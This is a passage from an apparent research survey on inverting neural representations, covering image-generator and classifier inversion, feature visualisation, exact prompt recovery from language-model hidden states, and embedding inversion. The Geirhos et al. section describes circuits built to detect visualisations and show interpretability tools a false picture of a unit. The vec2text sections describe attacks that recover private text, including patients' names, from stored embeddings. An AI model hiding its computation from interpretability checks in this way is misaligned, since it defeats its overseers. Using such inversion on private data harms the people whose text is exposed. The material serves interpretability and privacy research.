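Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, found that the resulting codes reproduce images well but are not proper noise. In the model DeepFloyd IF, the correlation between nearby pixels was 0.05 for true noise and 0.64 for the recovered codes. Rough shapes from the image were visible in the codes, and edits and blends made from them were worse than those made from true noise. Most of the damage occurred in the first steps of the inversion, in smooth areas such as sky. When Staniszewski and colleagues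 replaced the first two of 50 steps with fresh random noise, the correlation fell to 0.05, while the average reconstruction error stayed at 0.07. The corrected code statistically resembles true noise, but it cannot be the noise that produced the image, because part of it is newly drawn at random.

Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated images from known noise, inverted them, and measured separately how well each method recovered the image and the noise. Existing methods recovered the image reasonably well but consistently failed to recover the noise. Zeng and colleagues also generated images from points between the true noise and the recovered noise. If the two are nearly the same, all these images should resemble the original. Some methods that reconstructed images accurately did badly on this test. A new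 method, which uses gradient descent for the first inversion step and a different procedure for the rest, did better on all three measures. These comparisons require the true noise, so the test images must again be ones that the generator made.

### Where the analogy turns round

Generator inversion looks for an artificial code that reproduces a real photograph, and if no code does, the generator is at fault. With a steered language model, the target is an artificial activation. If no prompt reproduces it, that is a reason to doubt that the activation shows the model's normal operation, not a defect in the model. The reproducing input must also consist of tokens that somebody could give to the model, whereas a photo editor may accept an odd code as long as the picture is right.

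The counterpart of $W^+$ is therefore a search that can feed the model any vectors in place of those for real tokens. Such a search can fit the steered activation more closely, but that would not show that any prompt can fit it as closely. By the reasoning of Bau and colleagues, a failure could be more informative, since the search could also have chosen the vectors for real tokens. In either case, the researcher first has to show that the search works, for instance on natural activations from prompts they already have. Searching over real tokens is harder than searching over codes, because a prompt cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers have nevertheless found ways to recover prompts from natural activations.

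### Inverting image classifiers

Work on image classifiers comes closer to the present problem, because there the target is an activation and the search is for an input. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activations $t$ that a photograph produced at one layer of a classifier. They then looked for an image $x$ whose own activations $h(x)$ matched them, by minimising

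$$\frac{\lVert h(x) - t \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Their version of $R$ was crude. It penalised extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

They tested 100 photographs on a classifier with 20 layers. With their preferred settings, the average error was between 8.5% and 25.7% of the average distance between the activations of different photographs, depending on the layer. Images from the early layers were almost photographic. The deepest layers gave loose arrangements of parts, such as several copies of a flamingo or pieces of one in different places and sizes. The classifier computed nearly the same activations for these images as for the originals.

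Reducing $\lambda$ to a hundredth of its value lowered the error at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%, but with so little weight on naturalness, the images barely resembled natural ones. Every target came from a natural photograph that would have matched it exactly, but the search found a different image. Similarly, if a search finds gibberish that reproduces a language model's activation, a fluent prompt may also reproduce it.

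In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to invert an image classifier, as encoders invert generators. This network recovered an input image's colours and rough contours even from the classifier's predicted class probabilities.

### Feature visualisations and natural images

Feature visualisation requires less than inversion because it targets a single unit of a network. The researcher searches for an image that activates that unit as strongly as possible, typically starting from random noise. Many researchers have used these images to explain what a unit detects. The obvious alternative is to search a large collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most.

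Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic images with natural ones. Ten participants studied nine images that strongly activated a unit of the classifier Inception V1 and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the images they had studied were synthetic and 92% when they were natural; guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the scores were 72% and 91%. Because the questions are about photographs, natural examples may seem to have an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that explanations of a network are mainly meant to cover its behaviour on natural inputs.

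The task also produces scores that are too high, because participants can rule out an answer by working out what the unit does not detect. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two other classifiers and replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one classifier and 53.6% for the other. The advantage of natural images probably does not depend on this shortcut, though. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, participants scored 73% with a natural image and about 65% with a synthetic one.

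Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a visualisation can depart from a unit's normal behaviour. They deliberately built a small circuit into Inception V1 that acts as a hidden pathway. The circuit tells photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. The unit at its end responds to feathers in photographs but copies another unit when the input is a visualisation, so a researcher who visualises it sees a doughnut. Giving every unit in the last layer a false visualisation in this way lowered the classifier's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

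Geirhos and colleagues' second method, which needed no detector, relied on the fact that visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. They added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range. All 512 units in one layer of another classifier then had nearly identical visualisations, and the classifier's accuracy did not change. Templeton and colleagues held a language model's feature at ten times its maximum, which could also cross such a threshold.

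Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain circuits that somebody designed to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They generated a visualisation for each class's output unit and compared the activations it produced with those for photographs of the class at each layer. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat's activations were about as similar to a real cat's as an aeroplane's would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic and real cats both activated the "cat" unit, but through largely different processing. The check covered only output units in one classifier, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

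Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, except for very simple functions, knowing where a function has its highest and lowest values does not guarantee useful predictions of its other values. Visualisations can still be useful in practice, and participants did much better than chance with them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them alongside real examples to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

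Newer methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (2025) aligns them with the statistics of real images, and 58 study participants found them easier to describe correctly than older visualisations. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), other methods use diffusion models with text prompts to keep the images natural, but lose information about the unit when they convert images into prompts. Colin and colleagues show participants a synthetic image along with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responds in them. Making the images look more natural does not by itself answer the objection of Geirhos and colleagues, which concerns the computation that leads to the response. They suggest running their layer-by-layer comparison on every new visualisation method.

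## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

An image classifier can compute nearly the same activations for quite different pictures. If language models did this with prompts, a search for the input behind an activation might return an unrelated text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so an exact match can only be the original prompt. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, which researchers who work on this problem usually call hidden states, or just states.

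### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Some parts of a transformer are not injective by themselves. For instance, rescaling an activation to a standard length erases its original length. But a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context can take only finitely many prompts, and a space of hundreds of dimensions has ample room for each prompt to have a different hidden state.

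The theorem is about $r(s;\theta)$, the state at the last token of a prompt $s$ after the last layer, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. If the parameters start at random values and then go through any finite number of training steps, then with probability one

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for every pair of prompts. "With probability one" leaves room for exceptions, but a random draw has no chance of hitting them, much as a dart has no chance of landing on one exact point.

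To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the parameters as the variable. They define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, meaning that they produce the same last state. Every operation in the transformer is real-analytic: near any point, a convergent power series gives its value. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic too, and so is $h$.

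A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. For example, $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ is zero only on a circle, which has no area. A function that is merely smooth can be zero across a whole region and nonzero elsewhere, but a real-analytic function cannot, because it equals a power series near every point.

It is therefore enough to find one parameter setting at which $h$ is not zero. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, setting all the attention and MLP weights to zero makes each layer pass its input on unchanged. The last state is then the vector for the last token plus the vector for its position, and it is easy to choose these vectors so that the two prompts' last states differ. If the prompts differ only at an earlier token, one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in the attention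 part) can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy information from there. So the set of parameters at which these two prompts collide has measure zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of parameters at which any pair collides also has measure zero, and random starting values fall outside it with probability one.

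Training might still move the parameters onto that set. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a loss $L$ changes $\theta$ to

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

To press a region with volume flat onto a set without volume, the step would need a Jacobian determinant of zero throughout that region. This determinant measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near $\theta$. It is real-analytic as well, so again one non-zero value settles the matter. With all parameters at zero, Nikolaou and colleagues calculate it as

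$$\big(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\big)^d$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation and $w$ is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the probabilities that training aims for. The length of $w$ is below 1, so the value is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. A gradient step therefore almost never flattens volume, and no finite number of steps will bring randomly chosen parameters onto the collision set.

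### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof requires the activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside the MLPs, to be real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them meet this requirement. ReLU, an older activation function, does not meet it because it has a kink at zero.

The training assumption fits practice less well. The proof covers gradient descent on single examples, batches and the full dataset, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which uses earlier gradients to adjust its steps. Collisions caused by these optimisers would be surprising, but the theorem does not rule them out.

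The formal model also has a separate vector for each position. Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, instead encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, and the theorem needs a qualification for them. If a prompt repeats a single token, attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors and returns the same vector however many there are. The prompts "a" and "a a" would then have the same last state under any parameters. Llama and Mistral avoid this by default because they put a special start token before the prompt.

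Setting the parameters by hand can create collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. Rounding is a more practical concern, because it might make two states that differ in theory equal in memory. The theorem gives no minimum distance between states, so the size of the gaps has to be measured.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances between the last-token states of different prompts in six models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from Gemma 3. They used 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code, and compared all pairs, about five billion. They counted two states as colliding if they were closer than about $10^{-6}$, and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested separately, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Rounding the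 weights of three models to four or eight bits did not cause collisions either, and the smallest distances at the last layer increased.

Randomly chosen prompts seldom resemble each other, so as a harder test the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were mostly near-identical code snippets that differed by a few newlines at the end.

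In another test, 10,000 different Wikipedia passages each preceded the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was always "dog", but at the last layer of all three models tested, no two final states were less than about 3.5 apart. The prompts therefore matched in next-word behaviour without any of them reproducing another's state.

For practical purposes, therefore, the only input that exactly reproduces a natural activation at the last token is the prompt that produced it. If near matches are allowed, a tolerance of 0.002 at Llama's first layer is enough for at least one pair of different prompts to count as reproducing each other.

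### SIPIT: one token at a time

The algorithm, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Each state depends only on the text up to its position, so once SIPIT knows the first two tokens, it can identify the third from the third state.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and someone gives it the prompt "a b". Its states at the chosen layer are (0.9, 0.1) at position 1 and (0.4, 1.2) at position 2. SIPIT receives these two states and runs the model on candidate tokens:

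| Position | Tokens already found | State with a | State with b | State with c | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | a | (1.1, 0.5) | (0.4, 1.2) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.2) |

At position 1, only "a" gives the target hidden state, so the first token is "a". With "a" in place, only "b" gives the target hidden state at position 2, so the prompt is "a b".

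There are nine possible two-token prompts, and this method needs at most six trials to find the right one. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, there are $V^T$ possible prompts, but SIPIT makes at most $T \times V$ trials. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, and SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover one.

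Since stored states contain rounding errors, SIPIT accepts a token if its state lies within a tolerance of the target. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens after the same prefix. If the error is no larger than the tolerance, and the tolerance is below $\Delta/2$, then SIPIT accepts the right token and no other. At position 1 of the example, the closest two states are those of b and c, about 0.86 apart, so any tolerance below 0.43 is safe. In a real model, $\Delta$ depends on the prefix and is not known in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when no token fits, or setting it from states whose prompts are known.

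SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, instead of going through the vocabulary in random order. It feeds the model an adjustable vector in place of the next token's vector, uses gradients to adjust it so that the hidden state moves closer to the target, and then tries the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector. The vector only affects the order of the trials. SIPIT always runs the model on a token before accepting it, so it cannot end up with a match that no real input produces, which can happen in a search of StyleGAN's enlarged code space.

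On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, ten of which were random strings of tokens. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average to recover. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took over an hour for each. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts, ran even longer and recovered none of the prompts.

The method also worked on larger models and longer texts. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens, taking about 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 on Llama. Llama took longer largely because its vocabulary is four times the size. On both models, SIPIT tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. On GPT-2, it exactly recovered 150 prompts of 100 tokens. The average time ranged from 107 to 146 seconds depending on the source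 of the prompts, with random strings the fastest.

None of this works from the last state alone. The theorem implies that only one prompt produces that state, so recovery is possible in principle, but no efficient method is known. A search would have to guess the whole prompt before comparing states, and a poor match would not show which token was wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The problem matters for confirming interpretability findings because a researcher who patches one site often has only one state to reproduce, whereas steering at every position at least gives a target state for each one.

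### A slower search with a useful error signal

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for GPT-2 Small's input tokens using its last-layer states. SIPIT tries a real token after each adjustment of the free vector, whereas they adjusted the vector until it reproduced the target state or reached a step limit, and only then tested real tokens, starting with the one nearest to the vector. If no candidate reproduced the state, they kept the nearest one and moved on to the next position.

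The prompts were ten tokens long and came from C4, a large collection of web text. A prompt counted as recovered only if all ten tokens were right.

| Setting | Maximum steps | Candidate tokens | Prompts tested | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High-accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

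These rates understate how well the search works, because a single wrong token counts as a failure. If errors at different positions were independent, recovering 35% of ten-token prompts exactly would mean getting about 90% of the tokens right.

The fast setting recovered only 10 of 100 prompts from Wikipedia. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to a more uniform vocabulary and shorter, less formulaic sentences, but they have not tested that explanation. The drop still shows that a recovery rate measured on one kind of text can be far off for another.

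They also ran SIPIT on 100 of the C4 prompts. It recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting of their own method recovered 96% of the same prompts at 30.6 seconds per token. The difference comes mostly from how often each method tests a real token, since SIPIT stops as soon as one fits.

The rise from 35.0% to 97.5% has two causes, because the limits on steps and candidates increased together. With the number of candidates fixed at 2,000, raising the step limit from 250 to 2,000 increased exact recovery from roughly 14% to 84%, so better optimisation clearly helped. But 10,000 candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and a search that tested the entire vocabulary at each position would find the right token every time, wherever the free vector had ended up.

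Słowikowski and Majewski also provide a way to check whether a recovery has succeeded, which is more useful than the recovery rates. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and calculate the mean squared error between the resulting state and the target. They add up these errors along the prompt. In a batch of 2,000 prompts, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$ when the recovery was exact, no more than rounding error. When a token was wrong, the total jumped at that position and kept rising, because the wrong token also changed the states at all later positions. By the end of the prompt, the totals for failed and exact recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

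Calculating this signal doesn't require knowing the original prompt. It directly tests whether the recovered text reproduces the target states, which is what a researcher needs to check when the target's origin is unknown. A low total confirms the match, but a high total is as ambiguous as a failed generator inversion.

Some errors occurred even though the free vector reproduced the target state well. In these cases, the right token was not among the candidates nearest to the vector, much as a code in $W^+$ can fit an image without lying near any ordinary code.

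The search made the most errors on "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Of 542 errors in the baseline runs, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2 usually marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for common words lie close together, so even a small error in the free vector can put it nearer to a neighbour than to the right token. The search rarely got names, technical terms and digits wrong, and their vectors lie farther from others. The explanation is plausible, but these are counts of errors, not error rates, so common words would rank high even if all tokens were equally hard to recover.

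### Recovering a text from a single vector

The closest work to recovering a prompt from a single hidden state is on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, called its embedding. Search systems compare these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. Companies often store the embeddings of private documents, so researchers have studied how much of the text someone could reconstruct from them.

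Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, looked for the text whose embedding points most nearly the same way as the target $e$:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \cos\big(\phi(x),\, e\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model. Their method, vec2text, does not need the embedding model's weights, only the ability to run texts through it. One trained network makes a first guess from $e$. The embedding model then embeds the guess, and a second trained network receives the target, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected text. This repeats for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest version, the search follows several corrections at once and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

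The repeated correction accounts for nearly all of the success. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, embedded with an open model called GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right. After 20 rounds 40.2% were, and the strongest version reached 92.0%. The results for that version show how strongly the rate depends on length and on the kind of text:

| Embedding model | Texts | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
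|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | web passages | 31.8 | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | web passages | 80.9 | 8.0% |

Exact recovery depended on the kind of text as well as its length. Vec2text had not seen clinical notes in training, and on notes of at most 32 tokens its exact recovery fell to 26%, although it still got 89% of the patients' full names right. It had not seen Quora questions either, but these were short, averaging about 16 tokens, and it recovered 66% of them.

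In all three rows of the table, the recovered text's embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target. For the longer passages, the search usually found a text that differed from the original but had nearly the same embedding. When an embedding is the only target, a near match in cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that the words are the same.

Small changes to the target embedding also made the text much harder to recover. When Morris and colleagues added enough random noise to the embeddings to make search results about 2% worse, the word overlap between recovered and original texts fell to 13% of its earlier value. They were testing noise as a way to protect private data, and they used only ten rounds of correction. Still, the result suggests that a trained inverter could fail on synthetic activations, which may differ from its training data by much more than a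 little noise.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for GTR-base and for newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral. They kept all test texts between 60 and 80 characters, roughly 15 to 20 tokens of English, so that length would not distort the comparison between kinds of text. The rate of exact recovery, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces, ranged from 6.0% for code with GTR-base to 47.4% for health-related instructions with OpenAI's model. For Wikipedia passages, the rates were between 9.0% and 14.4%.

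These texts are shorter than those Morris and colleagues used, yet the rates are much lower. GTR-base, the model Morris and colleagues used, had the lowest rate, so the drop doesn't mean newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, followed only one correction at a time, and used different test texts. They also note that they had no baseline without the embedding. Many of the health questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", so a language model can guess part of such a question without the vector.

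Training takes a lot of compute. Elaasar and Lopes estimate that they needed about 773 GPU-hours for the three embedding models. SIPIT needs no training, but it requires the model's weights and a hidden state for every token.

Several newer methods avoid training a separate inverter for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents one called ZSInvert, which recovers the key meaning of a text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two others. ALGEN needs a small number of leaked embeddings to learn a linear map from the target model's vectors to those of the attacker's own model. Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples, has a language model propose sentences and scores them with a map that it keeps updating as it queries the embedding model. Approximate recovery may be enough to expose private information, but a text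 with the right meaning does not necessarily reproduce a particular hidden state.

Researchers can also recover prompts from a model's outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) introduced a method that uses the model's next-token probabilities over several generation steps. It exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many hidden prompts as earlier methods, and in one case raised the recovery rate from 17% to 60%. The full probabilities evidently contain much more information about the prompt than the words the model writes, so matching probabilities over many tokens is a far stricter behavioural test than matching the answer.

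### Targets with a known answer

In all of these tests, the researchers made the target by running a model on a real text, so they knew that a matching prompt existed. For hidden states, the theorem implies that this prompt is almost surely unique. The success rates therefore measure how reliably a search finds a prompt that exists, not how many synthetic activations have one.

SIPIT's guarantee has the same limit. It holds only if, at every position, the error is at most half the distance between neighbouring candidate states. That error is measured from the state that the true prompt produces, and a steered state may have no such prompt. SIPIT's perfect record on natural states is not evidence that one exists.

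## Finding inputs that match part of an internal state

SIPIT can recover the one prompt that produced a set of hidden states, but the prompt doesn't show what those states represent. The activation at the end of "John is on leave today" might represent who the sentence is about, the fact that somebody is away, or both. To find out, a researcher can collect other inputs that produce nearly the same activation and see what they have in common. This approach also works better for steered states than searching for one exact prompt, because ordinary texts may match the part of a steered state that a claim is about even if none matches all of it.

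### Inputs that share an activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the information in an activation $t$ by the set of inputs that nearly reproduce it:

$$B_\varepsilon(t) = \{\,x \in \mathcal{X} : d\big(h(x),\, t\big) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

This applies the near-match standard to all the inputs under study, $\mathcal{X}$, at once. If the matching inputs include "John has a cute dog" and many other sentences about John but none about Mary, the activation represents the subject of the sentence and little else.

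There are too many possible inputs to test each one, so Huang and colleagues train a second network, a decoder, to generate inputs from an activation. It learns by reproducing real inputs from their activations. On its own, the decoder would mostly return the original text, so they add noise to the activation and make unlikely tokens more likely during sampling. They then run the original model on every generated text, measure how far its activation is from the original one, and keep only the texts that are close.

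It is harder to be sure that the set has no gaps. If the decoder never wrote certain kinds of matching input, the inputs it did write would have more in common than the full set does, and the researcher would conclude that the activation encodes more than it really does. Huang and colleagues checked for gaps in one of their tasks by enumerating inputs. They also wrote inputs that should fall outside the set if their interpretation was right, and these always did.

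One experiment used a two-layer transformer trained to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. One test string contained three g's. After the attention part of the first layer, g was the letter to be counted in all the matching inputs, but strings with four g's were about as close as strings with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were within the tolerance. In the next layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, strings with three c's or three m's matched as well. The network had made the count more distinct and then passed it on largely without the letter's identity. Patching experiments confirmed that the count took this route.

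A network trained to add three-digit numbers was right 98% of the time, and the matching inputs showed why it sometimes failed. In 347 + 256, for example, the carry from the ones brings the tens to ten, which changes the hundreds digit too. All the network's mistakes came from not reliably passing this information along.

Huang and colleagues also tested InversionView on the language model GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already used specially designed patching experiments to trace this behaviour to a circuit, a group of 26 attention heads that work together. InversionView suggested a different role for only three of these heads.

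### Weighting inputs by closeness

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace the sharp boundary of this set with a probability that falls as the distance grows:

$$P(x; t) \;\propto\; k\big(d(h(x),\, t)\big), \qquad k(d) = e^{-d^2/2\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting $k$ to 1 within the tolerance and 0 outside it gives Huang and colleagues' set again.

To sample from this distribution, Luo, Zhou and Dong first fine-tune GPT-2 Small to write inputs for the task they are studying. They then freeze it and train additional layers that feed the target activation into it as it writes. They add random noise to the activations during training because, without it, the generator memorised which text belonged to which activation. Several texts could plausibly have produced the same noisy activation, so the generator learns to write all of them.

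They compared this generator with InversionView's decoder on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. On average, 3.5% of the generator's texts were outside the tolerance, compared with 10.2% of the decoder's. In the worst case, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%. Both methods can check texts and discard the ones that fail, so the improvement mainly saves computing time. The sentences came from templates with about three million possible combinations of names, places and objects, which makes them much easier to generate than ordinary text.

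The samples still need interpreting. Luo, Zhou and Dong turn a guess about what the activation represents into a function $f$ that labels each input, for instance with the name of the person who receives the drink. The feature consistency rate measures how often matching inputs keep the label:

$$\mathrm{FCR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,\,t_0)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\,t_0)}\; \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) = f(x_0)\big]$$

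Here $x_0$ is an original input, $t_0$ is its activation, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose that eight of ten generated texts keep the name for one original input and six of ten do so for another. The rate is then 70%. ("Feature" here means any property of the input that a function can label, not a direction in a sparse autoencoder.)

The rates largely agreed with the known circuit. The five heads that most consistently kept the recipient's name were all ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying names to the output or working against that copying. Heads that kept the repeated name, "John" in the example, were in earlier layers, as in the circuit. One head kept neither name but kept the object, "drink", which the task doesn't require.

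### Why a task vector works in only three layers

The same method helped explain a puzzling result from patching. Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave a language model a few translated words followed by a new one, as in "cup → coupe, fact → fait, lead →", and saved the residual-stream activation at the last token in one layer. They then wrote that activation into the same layer during a run on "black →". Although this prompt contains no examples, the model sometimes answered "noir", the French for "black". They concluded that the activation contains the task, "translate from English to French", and called it a task vector. But the patch worked only in a narrow range of layers, and it was unclear why.

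Luo, Zhou and Dong studied this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Their prompts covered six translation tasks, from English into French, Italian or Spanish and back. Each prompt contained four examples and a new word. For each layer, they generated prompts that nearly reproduced the layer's attention output at the last token, then calculated how often these prompts shared the original's task and how often they shared its new word. With six tasks and thousands of words, a random prompt is far more likely to share the task than the word, so the layers at which each rate rises are informative, but which rate is higher is not.

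Before layer 13, the generated prompts did not consistently share the task or the word. From layer 13 they shared the task, and from layer 16 they also shared the word. The patching results changed at the same points. In layers 13 to 15, the patched model often translated "black", as the task-vector account predicts. In later layers, it translated "black" much less often and more often translated "lead", the word from the prompt that had supplied the activation.

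So the activation still contains the task after layer 15, but it begins to contain the old word as well, and the patch carries both into the new run. Patching alone had shown where the transfer works, and the matching prompts gave a reason it stops. The explanation is convincing because it accounts for the particular wrong answers as well as the drop in correct ones.

The natural inputs here refine the patching result, but they don't reproduce the internal state of the patched run. As in the Louvre example, matching the copied activation is not enough. A text would have to match the patched and unpatched sites together, and nobody looked for one. The generated prompts also match only the attention output, whereas the patch replaces the whole residual stream. Because the generator wrote only translation prompts, other kinds of text might match too.

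Luo, Zhou and Dong also applied the method to refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, examining activations just before the model begins its response. When the original request was harmful, the generated requests were consistently harmful at every layer. They often kept the means of doing harm, such as writing an email, though less consistently in layers 26 to 31. They kept the type of harm less often, possibly because many requests fit several categories. An input that matches one of these activations may therefore share the original request's harmfulness, means of harm or type of harm, and a claim about refusal should specify which.

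This version of the method worked reliably only on inputs of up to tens of tokens, because the range of possible inputs becomes much more complex as they get longer. This rules out states that depend on a long conversation. The method covered models of up to eight billion parameters. A later version of *InverseScope*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, extends this to 14 billion and handles inputs unlike those in its training data.

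### Reviving dead features

For a claim about a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, the input only has to activate that feature. Researchers usually look for such inputs by running the model on a large collection of text. If nothing in the collection activates a feature, they call it dead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 29% of the features in some autoencoders for Gemma 2 were dead by this test.

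They looked for inputs by starting from what a feature does to the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction $v$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

One method takes the highest and lowest entries of $w$, which belong to the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. The other boosts the feature while the model reads random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. For each dead feature, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write 150 sentences based on the results and also combined the tokens at random into 1,450 short sequences.

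They tried this on 1,850 dead features. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% in the MLPs. Of the features that activated, 73% responded to the marker that begins every text followed by a single token, and 12% responded to one of the written sentences. Most of these inputs are therefore nothing like ordinary text, and any activation counted as success. The results still show that a feature can have a natural input even when a large text collection contains none.

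The boosting method starts with a synthetic activation and uses its effects to find a real input, much as the proposed confirmation would. But an input that activates a feature need not resemble the text that the model writes when a researcher boosts that feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what it promotes, for 100 features that passed tests of both descriptions. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the rest, one description was a more general version of the other, or the two complemented each other. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, two topics connected by the phrase "trade war".

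### Optimising a prompt towards a feature

A search can also improve a prompt step by step, as feature visualisation does with images. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, developed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which looks for the prompt $x$ that maximises

$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}\big)$$

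Here $f(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron or feature, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The sum lowers the score of improbable text, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. EPO uses gradients to choose promising replacements for single tokens, runs the model on the resulting prompts and keeps the best. It does this for several values of $\lambda$ at once, so the results range from fluent prompts to gibberish with higher activations.

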